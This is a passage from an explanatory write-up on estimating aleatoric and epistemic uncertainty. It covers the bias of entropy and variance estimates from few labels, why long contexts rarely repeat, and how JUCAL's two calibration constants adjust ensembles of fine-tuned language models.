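An ensemble of eight networks had about the same error on the photographs (0.308) as the procedure with two labels, and slightly higher accuracy (93.2% compared with 91.2%). For the faces, the "true" entropy came from only ten labels per image, so the error of 0.041 partly reflects a comparison between two estimates with the same shortcoming.

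(The error of 0.307 is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 0.17 for the average true entropy of the photographs. Frequencies from two labels underestimate entropy on average, so the error shouldn't exceed the true value by much. The average error may give each group equal weight instead of each image.)

Estimating entropy takes many labels because the entropy computed from a few labels' frequencies is too low on average. If the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats, but the estimate from two labels averages only 0.125 nats. Variance computed from two labels is also too low, averaging half the true value, but doubling it removes the bias exactly.

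For yes-or-no labels, the paper's variance guarantee requires about 74,000 pairs per group for an error of at most 0.025 with 95% confidence. Directly averaging half the squared difference within each pair requires only about 740 pairs, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error.

### Why long contexts rarely repeat

Different people can label the same photograph, but each new item in a sequence changes the history used to predict the next one. There are 1,024 possible records of ten coin flips but more than 10³⁰ of 100 flips, so a long record is very unlikely to occur twice. Most long passages of text also have only one actual continuation.

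Continuations sampled from the predictor can't replace real ones. If the predictor models the machine's outputs as independent, two simulated next outputs differ half the time, and the estimated noise variance is 0.25 again.

Pooling similar contexts works only if they are similar in the features that affect the next output. Grouping the machine's records by their last output gives a variance of 0.09 for the next output within each group, while grouping them by their share of heads leaves the variance at about 0.25. Choosing the right groups requires knowing that the next output depends on the last one, which is information the predictor lacked. A simulator avoids this problem because a researcher can restart it from the same state as often as needed.

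### Adjusting both parts together

Without repeats, held-out data with one label per input can still help to correct an ensemble. The two constants that *JUCAL* fits, mentioned earlier, turn the logits fₘ of member m into

(f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)) / c₁

where f̄ is the ensemble's average. Raising c₁ flattens the forecasts and raising c₂ spreads them out, but the constants don't act on the two parts separately. The earlier example of three networks, which forecast heads at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, shows the effect of each:

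| Adjustment | Average forecast | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.207 | 0.016 |
| c₁ = 2 | 0.590 | 0.237 | 0.005 |
| c₂ = 2 | 0.642 | 0.174 | 0.056 |

Log loss depends only on the average forecast, so determining both constants requires comparing different inputs. If the ensemble is overconfident mainly where its members disagree, raising c₂ helps there and changes little elsewhere, whereas a single constant applied to the averaged forecast would have to make every forecast less confident.

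The main tests covered six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with 10% of it. The ensembles combined 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters each. With 50 models, using two constants gave a lower log loss than using one or none in all 12 settings. On most of the data sets, five models with two constants also beat 50 models with one or none. The sets of labels needed to include the right answer with high probability, usually 99%, shrank by up to 20%.

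The adjusted estimates also changed roughly as they should when the amount of training data increased. With ten times as much data, the epistemic part fell on all six tasks for the ensembles of 50 and on five of six for the ensembles of five. The aleatoric part usually showed no consistent trend. The tests didn't compare the estimates with known noise, so they don't establish that either estimate has the right size.

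The constants can't help if all the members agree, as with a collapsed meta-trained ensemble. If every member models the machine's outputs as independent fair coin flips, all their logits are zero for any c₁ and c₂, and the aleatoric estimate stays at 0.25.
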